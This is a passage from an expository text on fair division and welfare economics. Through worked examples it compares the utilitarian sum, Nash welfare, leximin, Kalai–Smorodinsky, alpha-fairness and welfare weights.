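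Nash welfare also has the advantage of limiting envy when the goods are indivisible. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten identical objects, each worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Maximising the sum gives Ana all ten, and leximin gives Ana four and Ben six. In both cases, the person with fewer objects would envy the other even if we took one object away from the larger share. Maximising the product of their utilities gives them five each. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, prove that among rules that maximise the sum of some increasing function of each person's utility, only Nash welfare always limits envy to a single object. This is true even if we consider only cases where each person values all the objects equally, as Ana and Ben do. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that a broad class of other rules can't guarantee to limit envy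 to any fixed number of objects.

However, the outcome depends heavily on where each person's utility is set to zero. In the earlier example, Ben has an ache, so his utility is 2√y − 1 while Ana's is 2√x. If the planner measures Ben's utility as his gain over having none of the good, the ache cancels out and each gets half. If the planner multiplies the utilities as they stand, Ben gets 0.71 of the unit. Either zero point could be reasonable, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

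The disagreement point can also work against Ben. Suppose he has his original function, √y, and that without an agreement Ana would keep a quarter of the unit and he would get nothing. Her gain is then measured from a utility of 1, and maximising the product of the gains gives her 0.71 of the unit instead of half. Chen and Hooker object that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair agreement, even if the bargaining itself is fair. This seems right. If Ana took her quarter by force, the larger share rewards her for doing so.

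Maximising the product also means avoiding a utility of zero, even when this greatly reduces other people's utilities. In an example from Celine and colleagues, here with ten people and ten objects, person 1 values only object 1, at 10. Everybody else values the object with their own number at 1 and the previous object at 9. Nash welfare gives each person the object with their own number, so person 1 has a utility of 10 and the other nine have 1 each. If person 2 gave up their object, the planner could raise eight of the others from 1 to at least 9 without harming person 1. But person 2 would then have a utility of zero, which makes the product zero.

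Maximin and alpha-fairness with α above 1 lead to the same choice in this example. That choice is easier to accept if zero means that person 2 would starve than if it means that person 2 would inherit nothing from a distant relative.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed that everyone should receive the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Ana could have at most 2 and Ben at most 1, and giving each of them half the unit provides both with about 71% of their maximum. The rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. Those conditions are enough to determine the division for Ana and Ben, so the rule must give the same result as Nash welfare here.

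The two rules give different divisions when one person's best outcome changes. Suppose Ben can't use more than half the unit, so his utility stops rising at 0.707. Nash welfare still gives each person half, because the limit rules out only divisions the planner would have rejected anyway. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the limit lowers Ben's maximum utility, so he gets only a third of the unit. He and Ana then each get about 82% of their maximum utility.

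Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives condition with monotonicity. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes these two conditions as the difference between the rules. Suppose Cara and Dan divide their evenings between cards, chess and films. Cards give Cara a utility of 1 and Dan 0, chess gives Cara 0 and Dan 1, and films give each of them 0.75. Both rules choose films every evening. Then a concert series starts, which would give Cara 1 and Dan 0.7. Cara's best possible utility is still 1, and for any utility she might have, Dan can now have at least as much as before. Monotonicity therefore requires that Dan end up no worse off.

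Nash welfare breaks this requirement, because it sends them to a concert every evening and Dan's utility falls to 0.7. Kalai–Smorodinsky mixes concerts with some chess and gives each of them 0.77. But the requirement protects only the person whose opportunities improve. If Ben becomes able to use the whole unit again, his share under Kalai–Smorodinsky rises from a third to a half and Ana's falls. So Chen and Hooker's statement that nobody loses under this rule when more outcomes become possible is too strong.

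Moulin points out that both rules guarantee each person in a group of n at least 1/n of their largest possible gain, which is what they could expect if the group drew lots and the winner took everything. Maximising the sum does not guarantee this, and neither does maximin. Ben gets 0.447 when the planner maximises the sum, but tossing a coin for the whole unit would be worth 0.5 to him on average. Ana gets 0.894 under maximin, but the coin toss would be worth 1 to her on average.

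Critics object that Kalai–Smorodinsky rewards people for having more to gain. Chen and Hooker imagine a planner who spends money on people with colds so that they reach the same fraction of their potential health as patients with kidney failure. In an example by Moulin, two people share 10 grams of each of two vitamins. At first they absorb both vitamins equally well, and each gets 10 units of benefit. Then one of them turns out to absorb only half as much of one vitamin. The planner could still give both people 10 units by giving that vitamin to the other person and the second vitamin to the poor absorber, but Kalai–Smorodinsky reduces the poor absorber to 8.6 and raises the other to 11.4.

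Moulin finds this unappealing for vitamins but plausible for tastes. If two people share restaurant meals and one dislikes one restaurant because he can't smoke there, the other may reasonably get more of the meals there, as well as a few elsewhere.

### From transfers to alpha-fairness

The sum, Nash welfare and leximin belong to a single family, which Moulin derives from three requirements. The best known is the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*. It requires that the social welfare function not give a lower score to an outcome after utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if the transfer shrinks the gap between them and leaves their total unchanged.

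Changing utilities of 2 and 6 to 4 and 4 is a transfer of this kind. The product rises from 12 to 16 and the minimum from 2 to 4, while the sum stays at 8, so all three objectives satisfy the principle. The sum of squares violates it, because it falls from 40 to 32. The principle alone rarely determines whether Ana or Ben should get the good, since moving it from one to the other usually changes their total utility.

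Moulin's second requirement is that people whom a choice doesn't affect should have no influence on it. If Carl has the same utility in two outcomes, raising or lowering that utility in both should not change which outcome ranks higher. Endriss shows that maximin fails this test. It ranks utilities of 1, 7 and 8 equal to utilities of 1, 3 and 5, because both have a minimum of 1. If the person at 1 has 11 in both outcomes instead, maximin prefers the first, because its minimum is now 7 and the other's is 3. Leximin passes the test, because it ranks the outcome with 7 and 8 higher both before and after the change. A continuous ranking that passes must rank outcomes by the sum of some increasing function g of each person's utility.

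Moulin also requires that the ranking stay the same if we multiply everyone's utility by the same number. This leaves only three types of function for g: a positive power of utility, its logarithm, or minus one divided by a positive power. The Pigou–Dalton principle then excludes powers above 1, such as the square, because their slope rises with utility and the planner would favour people who are already well off. What remains is *alpha-fairness*:

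W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ ln uᵢ when α = 1

The parameter α can be zero or any positive number, and the ranking approaches leximin as α grows. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) derives an equivalent family for scoring how a buyer and a seller divide the gains from a trade.

Applying the formula to Ana and Ben gives a simple rule for any α:

Ana's share ÷ Ben's share = 4^((1 − α)/(1 + α))

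The ratio is 4 when α is 0, 1 when α is 1 and about 0.63 when α is 2. As α grows without limit, the ratio approaches 0.25, its value under the maximin division.

Under alpha-fairness, a unit of utility for a worse-off person counts as much as (u_high/u_low)^α units for a better-off one. When Ana and Ben each have half the good, her utility is twice his, so one unit for him counts as two for her if α is 1, four if α is 2 and eight if α is 3. Alpha-fairness thus quantifies prioritarianism, the view held by many philosophers that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

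Choosing α is difficult. Chen and Hooker complain that it has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, so a hospital manager would struggle to say whether it should be 1 or 2. The exchange rate helps a little, because the manager could decide how many healthy years for a patient expecting twenty would outweigh one more year for a patient expecting ten. But an answer that seems right for those two patients may have absurd implications for others. If α is 2, one more year for someone expecting one year outweighs one more year for each of 200 people expecting twenty.

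Chen and Hooker raise another objection to values of α of 1 or more. If α is 2, a utility of 1 for each of two people scores the same as 0.505 for one and 50.5 for the other, so extreme inequality can rank as high as equality. Values below 1 have a comparable problem. With α at 0.5, a utility of 1 each scores the same as 0 for one person and 4 for the other. An α of 2 at least ensures that no gain to the richer person can make up for pushing the poorer one below 0.5.

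### Threshold rules

Some researchers have looked for a parameter that is easier to interpret. Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed switching between maximin and the sum at a threshold Δ, measured in the same units as utility, and John Hooker and H. P. Williams extended one version of their rule to larger groups. Anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest counts as disadvantaged. For two people the score is:

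u_A + u_B if their utilities differ by at least Δ, and 2 × the lower utility + Δ otherwise

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes Δ as easier to apply than α, because a planner can ask how far above the worst-off patient someone must be before they no longer deserve priority. A small change in Δ can still change the outcome abruptly. Equal utilities for Ana and Ben score 1.789 + Δ, while the division with the largest sum scores 2.236, so Ben gets a fifth of the unit if Δ is 0.44 and four-fifths if it is 0.45. No value of Δ leads the planner to choose equal shares.

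A reversed version avoids this jump. The planner maximises the sum, but once someone's utility is more than Δ above the lowest, further gains to that person don't count. With Δ at 0.5, Ana gets 0.40 of the unit and Ben gets 0.60, so her utility is 0.5 above his.

In larger groups, the Hooker–Williams rule has another weakness. It counts everyone in the disadvantaged group as having the lowest utility, so improvements for anyone else in that group don't change the score. With Δ at 3, utilities of 0, 0 and 0 score the same as 0, 3 and 3. To solve this, Chen and Hooker replace maximin with leximin and maximise a series of functions, each fixing the utility of the next worst-off person. This takes account of everyone who is badly off but is much harder to explain to the people affected.

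### Sharing a radio

Moulin compares the sum, Nash welfare and leximin using an example in which five people share a radio with five stations. Person 1 likes only station a and person 2 likes only station b. Person 3 likes c and d, person 4 likes d and e, and person 5 likes c and e. Each person's utility is the share of the day when the radio plays a station they like.

| Objective | Stations a and b | Stations c, d and e | Persons 1 and 2 hear music they like | Persons 3, 4 and 5 hear music they like |
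|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | never | 33.3% each | never | 66.7% of the day |
| Nash welfare | 20% each | 20% each | 20% of the day | 40% of the day |
| Leximin | 28.6% each | 14.3% each | 28.6% of the day | 28.6% of the day |

An hour of station c, d or e pleases two people, while an hour of a or b pleases only one, so a planner who maximises the sum never plays a or b. Every mixture of c, d and e gives the same total. To find the leximin schedule, let x be the time for each of a and b, and y the time for each of c, d and e. Each flexible person hears music they like for 2y, so equal utilities require x = 2y. The times add up to 1, so 2x + 3y = 1, which gives x = 2/7 and y = 1/7. The Nash welfare schedule maximises x² × (2y)³ under the same constraint, which gives x = y = 1/5.

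Moulin thinks maximising the sum is too harsh on persons 1 and 2, and leximin is too soft on them because the other three deserve some reward for being easy to please. A requirement called average fair share supports this judgement. If everyone in a group likes the same option, their average utility should be at least the group's share of the population (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026, *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*). Persons 3 and 4 both like station d and make up two-fifths of the listeners, so they should hear music they like for at least 40% of the day on average. Nash welfare gives them exactly 40%, and leximin gives them less. Person 1 counts as a group of one and should get at least 20%, but maximising the sum gives person 1 less than that.

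The best rule also depends on what the radio is for. If the five people are far from home and each station broadcasts news from a different town, Moulin finds it more appealing to give people from each town equal listening time. But if the choice were between sinking boats and a rescuer could reach only one, he thinks we should help the boat with the most people, which maximises the sum. Maximising Nash welfare would mean choosing a boat at random, with each boat's chance proportional to the number of people aboard.

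### Who gains by lying?

So far the planner has known everyone's utility function. In practice, the planner may have to ask people for theirs, and they can lie. The table shows how much of the unit Ben gets if he misstates the scale of his utility while Ana tells the truth.

| What Ben reports | Ben's share under the sum | Ben's share under Nash welfare | Ben's share under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
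| ½√y | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| √y (the truth) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2√y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the planner maximises the sum, Ben should exaggerate his utility, because the good goes to whoever appears to gain most from it. Under maximin he should understate it, because the planner compensates whoever appears worse off. Under Nash welfare, rescaling his utility gains him nothing, because it multiplies the product of utilities by the same number for every allocation. Moulin shows that across the alpha-fair family, exaggerating helps when α is below 1 and understating helps when α is above 1.

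*FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a system that recommends food to households, gives similar examples with indivisible goods. Two people each get one of two foods. The first person values them at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second at 0.2 and 0.5. Maximising the sum gives the first person the food they value at 0.1, but if they double both their numbers, they get the food they originally valued at 0.3.

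*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) uses this point to argue for Nash welfare in systems that repeatedly allocate a resource by urgency. If people get priority for reporting greater urgency on an absolute scale, they have a reason to exaggerate. But a planner who ignores the scale also ignores honest reports of great need. When Ben was in severe pain and Ana had mild discomfort, he gained twice as much from the painkiller as she did, but Nash welfare would still have split it equally if the planner measured gains relative to having no painkiller.

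This rule is unaffected by changes of scale, and each of the other two is unaffected by a different kind of information. Moulin and Endriss describe these differences, which the table shows.

| Change to the recorded utilities | Sum | Nash welfare | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant to each person's utility | same choice | choice may change | choice may change |
| Multiply each person's utility by a different positive number | choice may change | same choice | choice may change |
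| Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility | choice may change | choice may change | same choice |

Given some basic requirements, including the Pigou–Dalton principle, each objective is the only one unaffected by the change in its row. The planner's choice of objective may therefore depend on what they can find out. To maximise the sum, they must compare how much Ana and Ben gain, but they needn't know who is better off. For leximin, they need only know who is better off at each possible division. For Nash welfare, they needn't compare Ana with Ben, but they need a meaningful zero for each person's utility.

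Nash welfare ignores scale, but people can still gain by misstating which options they like. Suppose seven people share three radio stations, a, b and c. Two like only a, three like a and b, Eve likes b and c, and one other person likes only c. Under leximin, a and c each play for half the day. Aziz and colleagues calculate that if Eve claims to like only b, each station gets a third of the day, and the time she enjoys rises from a half to two-thirds. The same lie works under Nash welfare, where it raises her time from a third to three-sevenths. Eve can safely hide her liking for c because it still gets some time for the other listener who likes it.

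Aziz and colleagues prove that such a lie can at most double someone's utility under Nash welfare, whereas under leximin the largest possible factor grows in proportion to the number of options. In their simulations, somebody could gain by lying in almost every case under both rules, but the gains under Nash welfare were never large. When people only say which options they like, maximising the sum gives them no reason to lie. However, Brandl and colleagues had earlier proved that every efficient rule with this advantage sometimes leaves a person with nothing they like, as maximising the sum does to persons 1 and 2.

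## When a fairness objective changes the outcome and when it does not

A planner who maximises Nash welfare gives Ben half the unit, and so does one who maximises u_A + 2u_B. At equal shares, giving Ana slightly more lowers Ben's utility by half as much as it raises hers, so counting his utility twice makes the loss equal the gain. The multiplier on someone's utility is their *welfare weight*. Choosing a fairness objective usually amounts to choosing these weights, so we can use them to work out when the objective changes the outcome from that of the plain sum, and whom the change helps.

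### Welfare weights

On the graph of the Pareto frontier, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, which gets flatter as Ben's weight rises. The planner moves this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the feasible set, and the point where they meet is the best outcome for those weights. A feasible set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The frontier of such a set has no dents, so the outermost line can touch it at any efficient point, given the right slope. Every efficient outcome therefore maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. Ana and Ben's feasible set is convex because their marginal utility falls.

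*Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems* (Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman, 2018) treats choosing welfare weights and choosing one efficient allocation as the same task.

Some efficient outcomes maximise a weighted sum of utilities only if one participant's utility has zero weight. Giving Ana the whole unit is one such outcome, because Ben's utility, √y, rises so steeply near zero that any positive weight on it would give him at least a small share. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes the need for zero weights as a standard limitation of weighted sums.

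Zero weights can also leave the planner indifferent to waste. Suppose Ben's utility were 4y − 4y² up to half a unit and constant after that, so that his marginal utility fell smoothly to zero. Giving each person half would be efficient, but the planner would choose that split only if Ana's weight were zero, since moving a tiny amount from Ben to Ana would barely reduce his utility. With zero weight on Ana, however, throwing her half away would score just as well. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* by having the planner maximise a series of weighted sums, each time choosing only among the outcomes that tied for best in the previous round. They prove that an outcome is efficient exactly when it can be selected by such a series in which the final weights are all positive.

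The weights behind alpha-fairness come from its formula. A person with utility u adds u^(1 − α)/(1 − α) to the score, and the slope of this expression is u^(−α). For small changes around the chosen outcome, the planner therefore acts as if each person had the weight

wᵢ = uᵢ^(−α)

Under Nash welfare, α is 1 and the weights are 1/u_A and 1/u_B. Ana has twice Ben's utility at the Nash outcome, so his utility gets twice the weight of hers. The table shows Ben's weight that leads to each division when Ana's weight is 1.

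| Outcome | Ben's share | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has nine-tenths | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Sum (α = 0) | 0.20 | 1 |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.59 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 0.50 | 2 |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 2 | 0.61 | 2.52 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 4 |

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) points out that raising α covers only part of the frontier, from the allocation that maximises the sum to the maximin allocation. Over that part, Ben's share rises from a fifth of the unit to four-fifths. No value of α gives him a tenth, which would require giving Ana's utility more weight than his, or nine-tenths, which would require favouring him after his utility had overtaken hers.

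Menahem Yaari's article *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) is named after four thinkers whose theories imply different weights. Edgeworth gave everyone the same weight, provided that utility was measured in just-perceivable increments. Maximin, the rule economists associate with Rawls, gives Ben's utility four times the weight of Ana's here, which makes their utilities equal. Nash's weights are inversely proportional to utility. Lloyd Shapley, as Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe his method, chose weights that relate what people receive to what they contribute. With only two people, Shapley's method gives the same result as Nash's, according to *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2008). Ana and Ben each get nothing without an agreement, so they contribute equally to reaching one, and their weighted utilities are also equal (1 × 1.414 and 2 × 0.707).

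Welfare weights needn't favour the worse off. If Ana already owns nine-tenths of the good, a planner who wants to leave things as they are must give Ben's utility only two-thirds the weight of hers. Economists sometimes use a similar approach, choosing what are called Negishi weights so that a competitive market's outcome maximises the weighted sum. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues propose a method that leads to the same weights when markets are complete and competitive. In their simplest tax example, a government with these weights redistributes nothing, while one with equal weights makes everyone's income and consumption equal.

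We can also work backwards from an existing division to the weights that would justify it. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) suggests doing this for machine-learning classifiers' decisions, to see how the implied weights differ between individuals or groups. Ben's weight of 0.67 means that anyone who defends Ana's nine-tenths has to explain why his utility should count for less than hers, though the weight alone doesn't prove the division unfair.

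The weight on Ben's utility that leads to each division depends on the units in which his utility is measured. Recording it as 2√y instead of √y would halve that weight, so a planner who doesn't know how Ana's utility compares with Ben's can't learn much from the weights.

A fixed weight also stays with the same person however well they do. If Ben's weight were always 10, he would get 0.96 of the unit and be far better off than Ana. *On weighted utilitarianism and an application* (Balasubramanian, 2014) discusses an alternative that assigns weights by rank, with the largest weight going to whoever has the lowest utility. If the lower utility counted ten times as much as the higher one, the planner would stop at equal utilities, because giving Ben any more would make Ana's utility the lower one. The same would happen if the lower utility counted four or more times as much.

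Some economists have proposed setting weights directly, without deriving them from a social welfare function, so that the weights can reflect ideas such as libertarianism. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) proves that this leads to inconsistent rankings of policies unless the weights have an essentially utilitarian structure. The weights u^(−α) avoid the problem because they all come from one formula.

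### When the sum and the fair outcome are the same

At the division with the largest total, Ben loses one unit of utility for each unit Ana gains. At an alpha-fair division he loses (u_B/u_A)^α units, the ratio of Ana's weight to his. One division can meet both conditions only if (u_B/u_A)^α equals 1, which for α above 0 requires u_A and u_B to be equal. Conversely, if the division with the largest total already gives Ana and Ben equal utilities, their weights are equal and the planner has no reason to change it.

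On a smooth frontier, away from its ends, maximin and any alpha-fair objective with α above 0 lead to the same outcome as maximising the sum if and only if that outcome gives everyone the same utility. Maximising the sum gives Ana and Ben unequal utilities, so even an α of 0.1 changes the outcome, though it raises Ben's share only from 0.20 to 0.24.

Whether a fairness objective changes the outcome depends on whether maximising the sum already makes utilities equal. The shares can still be very unequal. Suppose the good is a painkiller and Ben's utility function is 4√y − 2.68, so his pain is a little milder than in the earlier example. Maximising the sum gives him 0.8 of the unit and gives both people a utility of 0.89. Every alpha-fair objective chooses the same division. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) mentions other research on when the choices of Bentham and Rawls coincide.

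The objectives can agree at the ends of a frontier even when utilities are unequal. Suppose Ben has a utility of 5 without any of the good, and a whole unit would add only 0.1. Ana, with her usual utility function, gains more than Ben from every sliver and is still worse off than him after receiving the whole unit. A planner would therefore give her all of it under the sum, Nash welfare or maximin.

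The objectives can also agree at a sharp corner. In the example where Jones and Smith mix cocktails from 12 units each of two liquors, the frontier has a corner where both have a utility of 8. Suppose Jones enjoys every cocktail 50% more, which moves the corner to 12 for Jones and 8 for Smith. From there, raising Smith's utility by one unit lowers Jones's by three, and raising Jones's by one lowers Smith's by four-thirds. Maximising the sum selects the corner. A planner with moderate concern for fairness would also choose it, because alpha-fairness gives Smith no more than three times Jones's weight there for every α up to about 2.7. Maximin instead gives both a utility of 9.

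Inequality may also reduce total utility directly, for example by causing social conflict. Hooker models this in *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice* by subtracting a penalty from the sum, equal to β times the gap between the largest and smallest holdings. At equal shares, moving a small amount ε from Ben to Ana raises their combined utility by 0.707ε and widens the gap by 2ε. If β is at least 0.354, the penalty at least offsets the gain, and maximising the total leads to equal shares without any concern for fairness. Ana would still get twice as much utility from the good as Ben, so a planner who cared about that difference could disagree with the result.

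### Who gains as α rises

If Ana's utility function is twice Ben's, then at equal shares her marginal utility is twice his, which favours her. But her utility is also twice his, which divides her weight by 2^α relative to his. A small extra amount of the good therefore adds 2^(1 − α) times as much to the objective if it goes to Ana rather than Ben. She gets more than half the good if α is below 1, less than half if α is above 1, and exactly half if α = 1, where the two effects cancel.

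This is true for any shape of function with falling marginal utility, as long as everyone's function is zero with none of the good and differs from the others only by a multiplier. For functions of the form aᵢx^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, we can calculate the shares. The planner sets the effect of another sliver on the score equal for everyone:

aᵢ^(1 − α) × ρ × xᵢ^(ρ(1 − α) − 1) = the same number for each person

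Solving for xᵢ shows that each person's share is proportional to

aᵢ^((1 − α)/(1 − ρ(1 − α)))

When α is 0, the exponent is 1/(1 − ρ), the result Hooker derives for the sum. The table gives Ana's share when her multiplier is 2 and Ben's is 1. A low ρ means marginal utility falls quickly.

| ρ | Sum | α = 0.5 | Nash welfare | α = 2 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
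| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Maximising the sum gives Ben the least when marginal utility barely falls, because Ana gains almost twice as much per unit from the last of her share as he would from his first large portion. As ρ approaches 0, Ana's share falls towards two-thirds but never below it. In this limit, people receive resources in proportion to their productivity, which Hooker describes as the most equal distribution that maximising the sum allows when productivity differs.

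Maximin takes the most from Ana in the opposite case. When ρ is 0.1, a person's share has little effect on their utility, so the planner must take nearly all of Ana's share to bring her utility down to Ben's. People who object to one of these extremes may be thinking of goods that produce only that one.

Getting less of the good doesn't make Ana worse off than Ben. Her utility remains higher than his at every finite α.

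Nash welfare gives equal shares here only because the two utility functions have the same shape. In an exercise by Moulin, two people with utility functions x^(2/3) and y^(1/3) share one unit. Nash welfare gives two-thirds of it to the first person, although the second would get more utility from any given portion smaller than the whole unit. The rule gives more to the person whose utility rises by a larger percentage when their share grows by a given percentage.

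Unlike a multiplier, an added constant changes a participant's utility without changing their marginal utility. When Ben has an ache and his function is 2√y − 1, his marginal utility at equal shares is the same as Ana's, but his utility is lower. His weight is therefore higher at any α above 0, and he gets more than half.

| Objective | Ben's share if his function is √y | Ben's share if his function is 2√y − 1 |
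|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Nash welfare | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Someone who both gains less from the good and starts from a lower level gets an equal share at some α between 0 and 1. If Ben's function were √y − 0.35, for example, he would get half the unit at an α of about 0.5, and more than half under Nash welfare.

*Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) finds a similar pattern in rules for selecting people to receive a benefit. A common test of fairness requires the same selection rate in a disadvantaged group as in the rest of the population. Equal rates usually result from values of α well below 1, while Nash welfare (α = 1) often requires a higher rate for the disadvantaged group. But when selection would harm some members of that group, as a loan might harm someone who couldn't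 repay it, equal rates correspond to a larger α.

### Problems without a conflict

Suppose Ben's function were the same as Ana's. The planner could then swap the two people's utilities in any feasible outcome, so the feasible set would be symmetric. Because the set is also convex, it would contain the point halfway between the original outcome and the swapped one, where both people have the average utility and the total is unchanged. An equal outcome could therefore always achieve the largest total.

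Both conditions are necessary. The two people whose utility functions were x² had a feasible set that was symmetric but not convex, and maximising the sum gave everything to one of them.

A conflict can also disappear when people can transfer utility to each other one for one. Economists usually imagine these transfers as side payments of money. Suppose an object is worth £40 to Ana and £10 to Ben, and each gets one unit of utility per pound. If Ana gets the object and pays Ben £20, each has a utility of 20, and Ben is better off than if he had received the object. Every efficient outcome gives the object to Ana, and the payment determines how they divide the 40 units. The planner can therefore maximise the total first and then divide it fairly.

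The disagreement point may change the payment without changing who gets the object. If Ben owned the object at the start, trading it would create 30 units of surplus. Maximising Nash welfare would split this surplus equally, leaving Ana with 15 and Ben with 25.

But Ana must be able to pay. If she has only £5, the fairest available outcome is 35 for her and 5 for Ben, and all three objectives choose it. Transfers also no longer shift welfare one for one if a pound is worth more to one person than to the other, as it was when Ana had four times Ben's income.

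More generally, an outcome can be the most equal by every reasonable measure and also have the largest total. Goel and colleagues test for this by comparing the utility of the worst-off person, then the combined utility of the two worst off, and so on up to the whole group. If one outcome does at least as well as another at every step, it scores at least as well under any social welfare function that is symmetric, increasing and concave. (A function is concave if the average of any two outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores.) Such functions include the sum, the lowest utility and, with suitable scoring, Nash welfare. *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (2026) uses a closely related comparison, called majorisation, to judge allocations without first choosing an objective.

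The five people choosing background music are an example with indivisible options. If each person has a utility of 10 with music they like and 1 with music they don't, a programme that pleases three people gives utilities of 1, 1, 10, 10 and 10, while one that pleases two gives 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10. Compared in order from lowest to highest, the first programme's utilities are never lower, and the third is higher, so the sum and leximin both favour it.

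An equal division can maximise the total even when the feasible set is not symmetric. In the vitamin example, where one person absorbs one of the vitamins poorly, no division has a larger total than the one that gives both people 10 units of benefit. That division is therefore optimal under the sum and every alpha-fair objective, but not under Kalai–Smorodinsky. So a fairness objective can change the outcome even when equality and the total do not conflict.

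In Moulin's cocktail example, extra resources create a conflict between equal utilities and the largest total. With Jones and Smith's original utility functions, there is no conflict, because the corner where each gets 8 also has the largest total. Suppose the supply of liquor B then doubles to 24. The extra liquor suits Jones better because he uses two parts of B for each part of A, and any two utilities with u_J + 2u_S = 24 are now possible.

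| Objective | Jones's utility | Smith's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 12 | 6 |
| Maximin | 8 | 8 |

Maximising the sum now leaves Smith with nothing, although there is more to drink than before. Under maximin, the extra liquor benefits nobody. Maximising Nash welfare gives Jones some of the gain, but Smith still loses a quarter of the utility he had before the supply increased.

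For Ana and Ben, no division is best at every step of the test, because none achieves both the highest possible minimum, 0.894, and the highest possible total, 2.236. As a compromise, Goel and colleagues propose choosing the division with the best guarantee across all symmetric, increasing and concave objectives. Here that gives Ana 0.36 of the unit and Ben 0.64. Ben has the lower utility, 0.80, which is 89% of the highest possible minimum, and the total of 2.00 is also 89% of its maximum. Any other objective of this kind also reaches at least 89% of its maximum, provided it scores zero when both utilities are zero. This is a sensible choice for a planner who can't decide between objectives, but someone convinced that the worst off should come first has no reason to accept it.

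### Indivisible choices and lotteries

Planners often have to choose among a few fixed, indivisible options. Suppose one option gives Ana a utility of 4 and Ben 1 (4, 1), and the other gives each of them 2 (2, 2). Maximising the sum selects (4, 1), with a total of 5 compared with 4. Maximin selects (2, 2). Nash welfare ranks the options equally, because both products are 4. If the planner must pick one option outright, alpha-fairness selects (4, 1) for every α below 1 and (2, 2) for every α above 1, so a tiny change in α near 1 can reverse the decision.

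The planner can avoid this jump by drawing lots. If the planner chooses (4, 1) with probability p, Ana's expected utility is 2 + 2p and Ben's is 2 − p. Their product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest when p is a half. Maximising Nash welfare over expected utilities therefore means tossing a fair coin, which gives Ana an expected utility of 3 and Ben 1.5.

| Objective | Probability of (4, 1) | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
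|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 100% | 4 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| α = 2 | 24% | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| Maximin | 0% | 2 | 2 |

An α of 0.5 makes no difference because (4, 1) is at the end of the frontier. Moving towards (2, 2) means Ana loses two units of expected utility for each unit Ben gains, so the planner moves only if Ben's weight is more than twice Ana's. At (4, 1) his weight is 4^α times hers, which exceeds 2 only when α is above 0.5.

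The frontier between the two options is a straight line, so fixed welfare weights can't make the coin toss the only best choice. If Ben's utility counts twice, both options score 6, and so does every lottery between them. With any other weight, the planner picks one option for certain. Nash welfare selects the fair coin because its weights change with the probabilities.

Lotteries also make the set of feasible expected utilities convex. Suppose the options are (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). None is Pareto superior to another, but (2, 2) doesn't maximise any weighted sum, since for any weights at least one of the other two scores higher. A coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives each person an expected utility of 2.5. Once such a lottery is available, (2, 2) is no longer efficient in expected utility, and every efficient choice again maximises some weighted sum.

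An indivisible good can be shared by dividing the chance of receiving it. In the earlier hospital example, one dose of a drug would give Ana ten quality-adjusted years or Ben seven. If Ana's probability of getting it is p, her expected gain is 10p and Ben's is 7(1 − p). As functions of each person's own chance, these differ only by a multiplier, so the switch at α = 1 applies. The sum gives Ana the dose for certain, Nash welfare gives each a 50% chance, and maximin gives Ben a 59% chance to make up for his smaller gain. A lottery gives Ben some chance of living, but whoever loses it still dies.

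Drawing lots can also create a disagreement between objectives. Moulin describes three colleagues, Ann, Bob and Charles, whose computers need repairs that take 1, 4 and 5 hours respectively, with only one person to do them. If the planner must fix an order, Ann, Bob, Charles is best under both the sum and leximin, with waits of 1, 5 and 10 hours. Somebody waits ten hours in any order, and this one also keeps the other two waits as short as possible.

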